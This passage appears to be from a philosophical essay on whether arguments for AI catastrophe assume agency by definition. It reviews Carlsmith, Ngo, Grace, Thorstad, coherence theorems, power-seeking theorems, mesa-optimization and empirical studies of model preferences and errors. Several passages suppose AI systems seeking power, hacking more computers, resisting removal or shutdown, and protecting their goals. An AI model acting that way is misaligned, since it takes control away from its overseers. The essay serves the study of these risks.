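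The possibility Drexler describes, in which AI becomes extremely capable without agents playing much part, falls mostly under the second premise. Carlsmith gave that possibility a 20% chance. He noted that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness. He also thought people had often been wrong to predict that AI would need the same abilities as humans to do the same task. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little broad understanding of what is going on, though driving might seem to require it. If APS systems were not uniquely useful, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort".

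If a reader agrees with Drexler and puts the second premise at 20% instead of 80%, the product becomes 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 1.3%. The later figures can stay the same because they are already conditional on strong incentives. The reader can make this change without arguing about what "intelligence" means.

Carlsmith states the link from capability to agency as a premise with a probability below 100%, so evidence about engineering or business can count against it. If he had derived agency from a definition, the link would be certain and no such evidence could weaken it. This is a good answer, at least for his own argument, to the charge that arguments for catastrophe assume agency by definition.

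The total remaining risk is higher than 1.3%, however. Carlsmith points out that people might build APS systems even without strong incentives to do so, for instance out of scientific curiosity, and that systems lacking one of the three properties might still seek power.

### Ngo's and Bostrom's versions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had separated intelligence from agency a year earlier. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) argues from four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control as a result. The first premise does not imply the second.

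Ngo divides agency into six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Consequentialism here means choosing plans by their outcomes, and scale means taking distant and long-term effects into account. A chess engine plans but lacks scale, so a system can plan very well and still lack much of what Ngo means by agency. He also distinguishes the objective designers have in mind from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve, a distinction that many definitions of intelligence blur.

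*AGI safety from first principles* lists three ways AIs might end up with power. They might want it as a means to something else, they might want it for its own sake, or they might get it without aiming at it, for example because people gave it to them. Only the first depends on instrumental convergence.

It is less clear whether Bostrom treats agency as a separate premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) begins from a 2012 sentence in which Bostrom calls a value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many goals and situations. This definition assumes an agent with a goal, and Ngo and Carlsmith turned that assumption into a stated premise.

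Carlsmith's explicit premise about agency does not help versions of the argument that leave it out. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses one with only two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions agents, so anyone who defends the second has to explain why extremely powerful systems would act against people at all.

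### Grace's objection that the agents may be too weak

Even if a defender states the premise about agency and gives evidence for it, the evidence may support only a weaker kind of agency than the argument needs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts raised this problem in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a year after Carlsmith's report. She begins by outlining the usual argument, in which the first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. The reasons she lists for this step are the ones behind the other three replies to the charge: economic value, training and coherence. She objects that "goal-directed" may mean one thing in these reasons and another in the rest of the argument.

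Grace describes the dangerous kind of goal-directedness as utility maximization, which means always doing whatever best promotes a fixed ranking of outcomes, given one's beliefs. She illustrates the range with a thermostat. A slightly better thermostat might also control the windows. A system much further along the range would upgrade your house, buy research, influence your culture and build a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. Nothing physical can be a perfect utility maximizer because the calculations are too hard, so she calls people and all real goal-directed machines "pseudo-agents". *Weak* pseudo-agents make some outcome much more likely but don't search for new ways to bring it about.

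One of her examples is a house-tidying robot that follows a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy reliably for years, but it isn't searching for ways to make the house tidy, so we have no reason to expect it to find a strange new one, like locking the family out.

Her other example, an AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible, is closer to the systems that worry people. It makes strategic plans and forecasts how the business will develop, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. Companies could want such systems and train them successfully. The usual reasons for expecting goal-directed AI would then be correct, but the systems might pose little danger of taking over.

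Grace thinks short-term goals could have a similar effect. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend the time making money to invest in better chess-playing.

Grace argues that the pressures toward goal-directedness have finite strength, that disaster requires some amount of goal-directedness, and that nobody has measured either the strength or the amount. She doesn't claim to know that AI will stay weakly agentic. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that her objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if one changes the argument slightly. Carlsmith's version of the argument is an obvious one to try, since he deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization.

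### Whether "agentic planning" has the same ambiguity

The tidying robot isn't an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't use a model of the world to choose what to do. He adds that all complex thinking consists of many simple steps, so we can't rule out planning just because a system consists of if-then rules. The Walmart system does seem to qualify, because it makes and executes plans using a model of the business world. If that model also covers what the system could do with more computers or political influence, and the system uses this in planning, it is also strategically aware. Yet by Grace's description it doesn't try to take over.

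Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which an AI controls an electrical grid that should supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. The AI could hack into more computers to work out better ways of doing this, or resist people who try to remove it. He accepts that a strategic planner might never consider such plans, and that training might teach it not to, so he presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim rather than a conceptual one. But he finds this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking plans that it was in a position to see would work.

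It looks less delicate if Grace is right about how such a system would plan. Carlsmith imagines a planner that would consider every useful plan unless something stopped it. The Walmart system might come up with only the kinds of plan that business people make, so it wouldn't need a special habit of avoiding the others. We would have to find out how real systems search for plans to know which account is more accurate.

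Carlsmith also says he tried to build a prediction into his definitions, that we should expect a system to seek power if power would promote its problematic objectives and the system can recognize this. This gives "agentic planning" two readings. In the weak sense, a system only has to use a model of the world to make and carry out plans, as AlphaGo does within its game. In the strong sense, its planning must also be robust enough to justify the prediction about power. Businesses' desire for AI that carries out plans is good evidence for the second premise in the weak sense, but the fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power, requires the strong sense. Carlsmith warns that people could "conflate weaker vs. stronger concepts at different points" in their reasoning. So the argument is still open to the equivocation that Müller and Cannon describe, but on "agentic" instead of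 "intelligence".

A defender can avoid this ambiguity by using the strong sense throughout and lowering the probability to match. Suppose a reader accepts the 80% for weak agentic planning, but thinks there would be strong incentives in only half of those cases to build systems that also plan in the strong sense. The second premise falls to 40%, and the product to about 2.6%. The ambiguity makes the argument less probable without making it circular.

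### Whether agents would seek power by default

Philosophers disagree about whether agents in the strong sense would seek power if developers built them. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's sentence combines the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that many agents are therefore likely to pursue it. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

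Carlsmith had answered a similar objection by pointing to people's circumstances. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the likely return doesn't justify the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This fits well with the bank example. Unlike picking up the check, robbing the bank hurts people, so how far an agent goes depends partly on how much it cares about those it would hurt. That is a question about alignment, which Carlsmith also makes a separate premise.

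Thorstad is more hopeful than Carlsmith about alignment. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a capable model can understand what people mean by a crude instruction. But Carlsmith worries about whether AI will *pursue* what we want, and a good answer in a chat is weak evidence that it will.

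Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad examines one such attempt, a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three other states, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four states. The best state is in the room in 18 of them, so three quarters of the assignments give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

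Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in three quarters of the assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and engineers would have an easy solution. If we think a sensible agent would treat all nine states as much the same, we shouldn't have trusted the counting. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not shuffled versions of them. The count would be a good guide only if developers were about equally likely to produce each assignment, but they train systems for particular purposes.

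The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also considered agents with randomly chosen desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that such agents are biased toward keeping those desires and toward choices that leave more choices later, though neither is guaranteed. But he thinks such an agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

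Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He says it is "not at all obvious" whether AI with sufficient cognitive capabilities must be agentic, so he too treats agency as a separate question. He then assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and has randomly generated final goals. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that such agents would seek power, but that it may not help us predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. If one option offers more money and the other more time, for example, the better choice depends on what the agent means to do with them.

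This problem shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, and it can't do better than that, whatever its goal is. Tarsney's result is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of taking control, which would also be the most dangerous ones.

But he assumes an expected-utility maximizer, so his result doesn't apply to Grace's weak pseudo-agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that stories about instrumental convergence tend to involve an agent with one overriding goal, while a language model chooses its replies partly at random and learns from texts that express many different human goals. That is a fair description of a chatbot, though a model could still stick to one objective throughout a long task. Tarsney mentions the argument that we should expect sufficiently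 optimized agents to behave like expected-utility maximizers because any other agent would be open to sure losses, but he is sceptical of it.

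## The reply from coherence theorems

Tarsney doubts the argument that an agent must maximize expected utility or leave itself open to sure losses. Other people have used that argument to answer the charge directly. If it works, it is a stronger answer than Carlsmith's, because agency would follow from competence and nobody would have to add it as a premise with its own probability. The reasoning goes like this:

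1. A very capable system won't make choices that are wasteful by its own standards.
2. If a system never makes such choices, we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
3. A system that maximizes expected utility steers toward the outcomes it values most.

So very capable systems will be goal-directed, however anyone defines intelligence.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this reply. He predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. In a talk, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he illustrated why with a chess program that also has to play checkers. It must weigh one game against the other before each action, and a utility function lets it do so. He later argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that any irrationality in a system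 is an opportunity for self-improvement, so such systems will become increasingly rational. Yudkowsky argued for expected utility at length in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

### The axioms and the money pump

The best-known theorem behind this reply is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

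- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

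Suppose an agent's utilities are 10 for a car, 6 for a motorbike and 0 for nothing. A 70% chance of the car has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent would choose that gamble over a guaranteed motorbike. It would choose the motorbike over a 50% chance of the car, which has an expected utility of only 5.

The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist for any agent that satisfies the axioms. The agent doesn't have to calculate with them or contain anything that corresponds to them.

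The theorem also doesn't mention waste. The usual way to connect the axioms with waste is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by his own standards. Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap what he has for something he prefers. He starts with A:

- He pays 1 dollar to swap A for C.
- He pays 1 dollar to swap C for B.
- He pays 1 dollar to swap B for A.

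He now has A again, is 3 dollars poorer, and would willingly start over. Omohundro's example, which appears in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, is a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis. A very capable system would presumably notice that it kept paying to return to where it started.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

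The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last step of the reply in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any system, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to the system's exact history and 0 to every other. Every system therefore maximizes some utility function, including systems that pursue nothing, such as a rock. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a creature that only twitches, with a utility function that returns 1 for whatever it does. Drexler similarly remarked that trivially simple systems can meet the usual conditions for rationality.

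The trick even works for the trader. If his utility function assigns 1 to the history in which he pays 3 dollars and ends up with A, then every swap was the best choice available to him. We think he wasted his money only because we assume he cares about what he ends up with.

So the reply uses "maximizes expected utility" in two senses. In the second step, the utility function can be about anything, including the exact sequence of the system's own movements. In the third step, it has to be about outcomes in the world, because otherwise maximizing it needn't involve pursuing any particular outcome.

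A defender can fix this by considering only utility functions over outcomes. The taxi passenger is then wasting money, since she pays three fares and ends up where she began. But the restriction shouldn't be so tight that only the final location counts, or we would also have to call a tourist irrational for taking a scenic drive that ends back at her hotel.

Yudkowsky's test is that talk of preferences must shorten our description of what we observe. This rules out the trivial utility functions too, because they have to spell out the whole history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

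These restrictions are sensible and let us say something useful about agents. But a defender who restricts the argument to systems that care about outcomes has assumed what critics say needs evidence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to things that have preferences. A superhuman translator with no preferences about the world can't have circular ones, so nobody can pump money out of it by offering it trades.

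Omohundro's argument has the same gap. He wrote that the drives he described would appear in advanced systems "of any design", but his derivation starts with "goal-seeking systems". Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect very competent systems to be agents, but he doesn't think coherence arguments are among them.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argued against the middle step. An option is dominated if another available option is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People in AI safety often say that theorems show an agent is liable to choose dominated options unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this.

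| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | A reason why breaking an axiom leads to dominated choices |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
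| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any mention of losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility | A reason why the agent's preferences are complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness. Thornley argues that this axiom isn't trivial, even though an agent offered two things has to do something. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of 10 dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg might not make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

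Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to cover them. Statisticians also have mathematical tools for them. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* describes how to represent them with a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution used in the standard theory.

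There is a money pump for completeness too, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and might accept an offer to swap it for B, since it prefers neither. For the same reason, it might then accept an offer to swap B for A-minus. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

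But the agent didn't have to accept both offers. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it refuses A-minus and keeps the album. It hasn't acted against any preference, because it had none between A-minus and B.

The rule never makes an agent that thinks ahead take something it likes less than another available option. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A, and the agent likes Y even less than X. Then both options are worse than A, and an agent that had thought ahead would have kept A. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own choices. Real systems often won't know what is coming, but then we can blame their losses on ignorance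 instead of on their preferences.

In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with money-pump arguments for all four axioms. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so an agent with gaps can resist those arguments as well.

In the discussion of Thornley's post, Shah proved a small theorem. If an agent has a fixed price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't go in a circle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out circular preferences, and expected utility requires more than that. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems as Thornley defines them, though he found the definition odd and thought people had already made the underlying criticism.

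Thornley's objection matters less for the charge than Shah's does, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still be dangerous. A machine might always want more steel paperclips and more brass ones, but not rank one kind against the other. It wouldn't be an expected-utility maximizer, but it would still have good reason to acquire more metal. The danger depends on which options the agent doesn't rank. If it doesn't rank being switched off today against working until tomorrow, even when either option is made slightly better or worse, it can decline to give up even a little to keep itself running without acting against its preferences.

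Such an agent may also be hard to identify from its behaviour. An observer who saw it swap A for B and then refuse A-minus could explain both choices with an ordinary ranking that puts B on top. They would see the gap only by watching the agent in other situations, such as one where it was never offered A and took A-minus over B.

### A pressure toward coherence

Grace defends a weaker form of the reply. She argues that coherence arguments can discourage behaviour that they permit, so they exert a force toward goal-directedness even though they don't logically require it.

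The trader, for example, might notice that he has paid 3 dollars to end up with what he started with. If he cares about his money, he is much more likely to drop his preference for C over A than to decide that he wanted to make those three swaps all along, though no theorem forbids the second response. He would then rank A above B and B above C, and consistently try to get A. His behaviour would become more goal-directed because his inconsistency was losing him money he valued.

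This is the most convincing version of the reply, but it applies only to a system that already values something and is under pressure to become consistent. The system might revise itself, as Omohundro expected, other people might exploit its inconsistencies until it or its owners put a stop to this, or developers might train harmful inconsistencies away. Otherwise, a system could stay inconsistent indefinitely. Nobody has measured how strong these pressures are, as Grace herself later pointed out.

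Coherence also doesn't increase the scope of a system's goals. Drexler's system, whose only goal is to translate one sentence within the next second, can satisfy all four axioms.

### Whether larger language models have more consistent preferences

If capability brings coherence, more capable language models should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Utility Engineering*, at least in the models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In the main experiments, they tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, generally asking each question ten times.

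Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard normal curve's cumulative probability. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model resembles something with a utility function.

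The fit improved steadily with scale. Preference cycles like the trader's became rarer, making up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. In 20 further scenarios, a starting situation led to a good or bad ending with some probability, and larger models valued the starting situations more as means to the endings. This pattern disappeared when they made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

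These findings roughly match what the coherence reply predicts, but they mostly concern stated preferences. If we asked a good model which of two cities is larger, its answers would contain very few cycles, but we wouldn't conclude that it wants cities to grow. Consistent answers show that the model has a stable ranking, which it may or may not use to decide what to do.

One experiment comes closer to testing whether models use their rankings. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, which shows that the ranking carries over to a different kind of question. But naming a painting is not the same as trying to save one, and a strict utility maximizer would name its favourite every time.

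We also can't tell from the study whether models have preferential gaps. When models had no clear preference, they often chose by letter. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers to 50–50, which made the utility model fit much better. But a model with a preferential gap between an egg and an album could answer the same way.

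Their formula can even fit a gap in preferences as if it were noise. Suppose the egg with a dollar has an average utility of 0.1 and the egg alone −0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the album has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula then predicts that a model will choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone more than 99% of the time, but will choose either of them over the album about half the time. A good fit therefore doesn't show that preferences are complete. Researchers could test for completeness by adding a small bonus to one side of the 50–50 choices and seeing whether the answers change.

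Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, which resembles the goal protection on Bostrom's list. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist such changes. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, the opposite of what someone worried about power-seeking would expect. Here too, the evidence is about what models say in answer to short questions.

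### Whether models' errors become more random on long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in a different sense. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They ran models many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

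error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

In the coding tasks, they scored a program by which tests it passed. For example, two models might each fail, on average, half the tests on a two-test task. One always passes the first test and always fails the second. Its error is 1, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other passes each test half the time, at random. Its error is also 1, but 0.5 of that is bias² and 0.5 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

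The measure describes a model's errors, not its overall behaviour. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test on any attempt has an incoherence of 0.9, though it is far more reliable than either model above.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so this might only have shown that models are more erratic on hard questions. To check, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

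As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. Averaging 32 attempts by the model that passes each test half the time would cut its variance from 0.5 to about 0.016, and its incoherence to about 3%. But an agent can't average its attempts at an action like sending an email.

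Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence that coherence doesn't rise automatically with capability. It is compatible with the results in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in short answers and still make erratic mistakes in a long task.

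We also can't tell from the incoherence measure whether a model is pursuing a goal. A tired chess player makes unpredictable blunders while trying as hard as ever to win. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question 30 times probably has a misconception, not a secret aim. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers because bias can only be defined relative to a target. They believe that the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. They say that where training objectives are badly specified, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

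In the experiment that comes closest to goal pursuit, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers take to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it steadily over many steps. But these models learned only to copy individual steps and received no reward for reaching the lowest point, so the result may not carry over to systems that developers reward for finishing a task.

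Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that coherence arises automatically. Very few of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AI to act like an optimizer "without considerable effort". This is a good objection to the view that competence alone makes a system an optimizer. But systems that translate French well are also a tiny share of possible systems, and developers put in the effort to build those.

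## The reply that training produces goals

Hägele and colleagues doubt that AI will act like an optimizer unless somebody puts in considerable effort. Developers do put in that much effort, but to improve performance on tasks. The third reply to the charge is that this effort also tends to produce goals, whether or not anyone intends it. This is a claim about the effects of training, so it shouldn't need any particular definition of intelligence.

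### Learned optimization

Training usually works by gradient descent, a search that changes a neural network's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves its score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when this search would find a network that itself carries out a search.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. When training produces an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Its internal objective may differ from the score the developers used to train it.

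Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence gives a planner and a giant lookup table the same score if they act alike, but only the planner is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Learned optimization therefore doesn't follow from that definition of intelligence, and Hubinger and colleagues have to explain why training would produce the planner.

Their main explanation is that search copes well with variety. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy, and training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend them on fixed rules, which it has to divide among the N kinds of task. It can also spend some on building a search procedure that works for every kind. If the procedure does x bits of work on each task and costs f(x) bits to build, each task gets

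(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, each bit of search takes 10 bits to build, and limits on computing power cap x at 50. Full use of search then takes 500 bits, leaving 500 for fixed rules. With 5 kinds of task, fixed rules alone give each task 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 bits, while full use of search gives 500 ÷ 5 + 50 = 150. With 100 kinds of task, fixed rules alone give 10 bits and full use of search gives 55. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is only a toy model. It assumes that a search procedure needs about the same number of bits to build however many kinds of task there are.

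They also argue that search is compact. Writing down every turn in a long maze takes a lot of information, but a program that can solve any maze is short. Since learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, training might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

The argument has these premises:

1. Developers search for systems that score well on their tasks.
2. If the tasks are varied or complicated enough, a system that searches for good actions will score better, or be simpler, than one that follows fixed rules.
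3. Learning algorithms can reach such a system through small improvements.

The conclusion is that training will sometimes produce systems with objectives of their own. None of the premises includes a definition of intelligence, and evidence could count against any of them. The third is the most doubtful. A search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place, in which case gradient descent might never find one. Penalizing slow systems would also favour ready-made rules. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many separate AI services, much as Drexler recommends. Language models, by contrast, handle very varied tasks, and many now write out long working before they answer, which lets them store intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues expected both task variety and the ability to store intermediate results to favour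 search.

Still, a maze-solver that searches for paths needn't have any goal after it leaves the maze. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would lead to coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. So their argument gives some reason to expect agency within a task, but not yet a goal that lasts beyond it.

### From planning to broad goals

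In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) try to show how training could produce goals, instead of assuming them in the definition of intelligence. They say that a system plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They imagine developers training a large model to predict data, then training it on a wide range of computer-based tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

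Their case for goals comes down to three premises:

1. Developers want systems that do well at tasks where actions have effects much later, such as scientific research.
2. Planning toward outcomes is an efficient way to do well at such tasks, so training will increasingly produce systems that plan.
3. The goals these systems learn will often apply well beyond the tasks in training.

Ngo and colleagues define AGI by its performance on cognitive tasks such as writing software or running a company. They first argue that AGI will have goals, and only then cite Legg and Hutter to argue that highly intelligent agents would be very effective at achieving their goals. The argument that AGI will have goals would be just as strong without the citation.

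Their best-known example for the third premise is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. They suggest that a model might similarly learn to follow instructions over much longer periods than those used in training. "Follow instructions" is also a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English", so a bias toward simplicity could favour it.

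InstructGPT shows that trained behaviour can spread to new circumstances. But the model didn't need a goal beyond its reply in either English or French. Going from English to French is also rather different from going from a one-hour task to a ten-year plan. Ngo and colleagues could reply that developers may train systems directly on long tasks, and would then rely less on generalization. They leave open how far existing networks have internal goals, and claim only that such goals will become much more common.

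### Persistence without a matching goal

Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behaviour instead of internal structure. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of their book's online supplement, they say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. It need not have feelings.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* starts from two premises. The first is that companies will train AI to solve harder and harder problems, and the second is that systems which persist when they hit a roadblock solve more of them. Training amplifies whatever works, so it amplifies persistence. The piece leaves open how hard a problem has to be before it requires persistence. It allows that Alzheimer's disease might turn out to have a simple drug treatment, but suggests that a cure for ageing requires something dogged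 and strategic. Given how it uses the word "wanting", the premise about persistence comes close to saying that hard problems require wanting. But that premise is a claim about hard problems, and it could be false even if intelligence includes steering.

They add that the resulting wants may not match what training selected for. Soares claims this separately in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, where he says that a system can behave as it needs to to hit a target without wanting that target. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people want good meals and admiring friends.

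Another of their examples can be used both for and against the reply. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* describes how squirrels survived more winters if they had an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel may not even know that hiding nuts means having food later. Beavers plug holes at the sound of running water but ignore a visible leak that people have made silent. A beaver that wanted a watertight dam would plug the silent leak too. In these animals, selection for success produced a habit tied to a cue rather than a goal that adapts to new circumstances.

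Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AI systems have shallow drives of this kind, such as an impulse to flatter users, and that a superintelligence might inherit a messy collection of them. That could well happen, but a shallow drive would still have to develop into the pursuit of some long-range outcome, and people are the main evidence that this step occurs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case rests on the analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, which Hubinger and colleagues also use but don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. However, experiments could test the claim that training on hard problems increases persistence.

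The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raises a different objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He writes that if AI seems goal-oriented, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency." Defenders of this reply agree that the behaviour comes from training, but trained behaviour can still be the pursuit of a goal, as it is when a sheepdog bred and trained to herd pursues sheep.

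### Whether systems learn to seek reward

Drexler argued in section 18 of his 2019 report that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. In *The Resource Frame* he adds that training a system to win games doesn't train it to want to play them.

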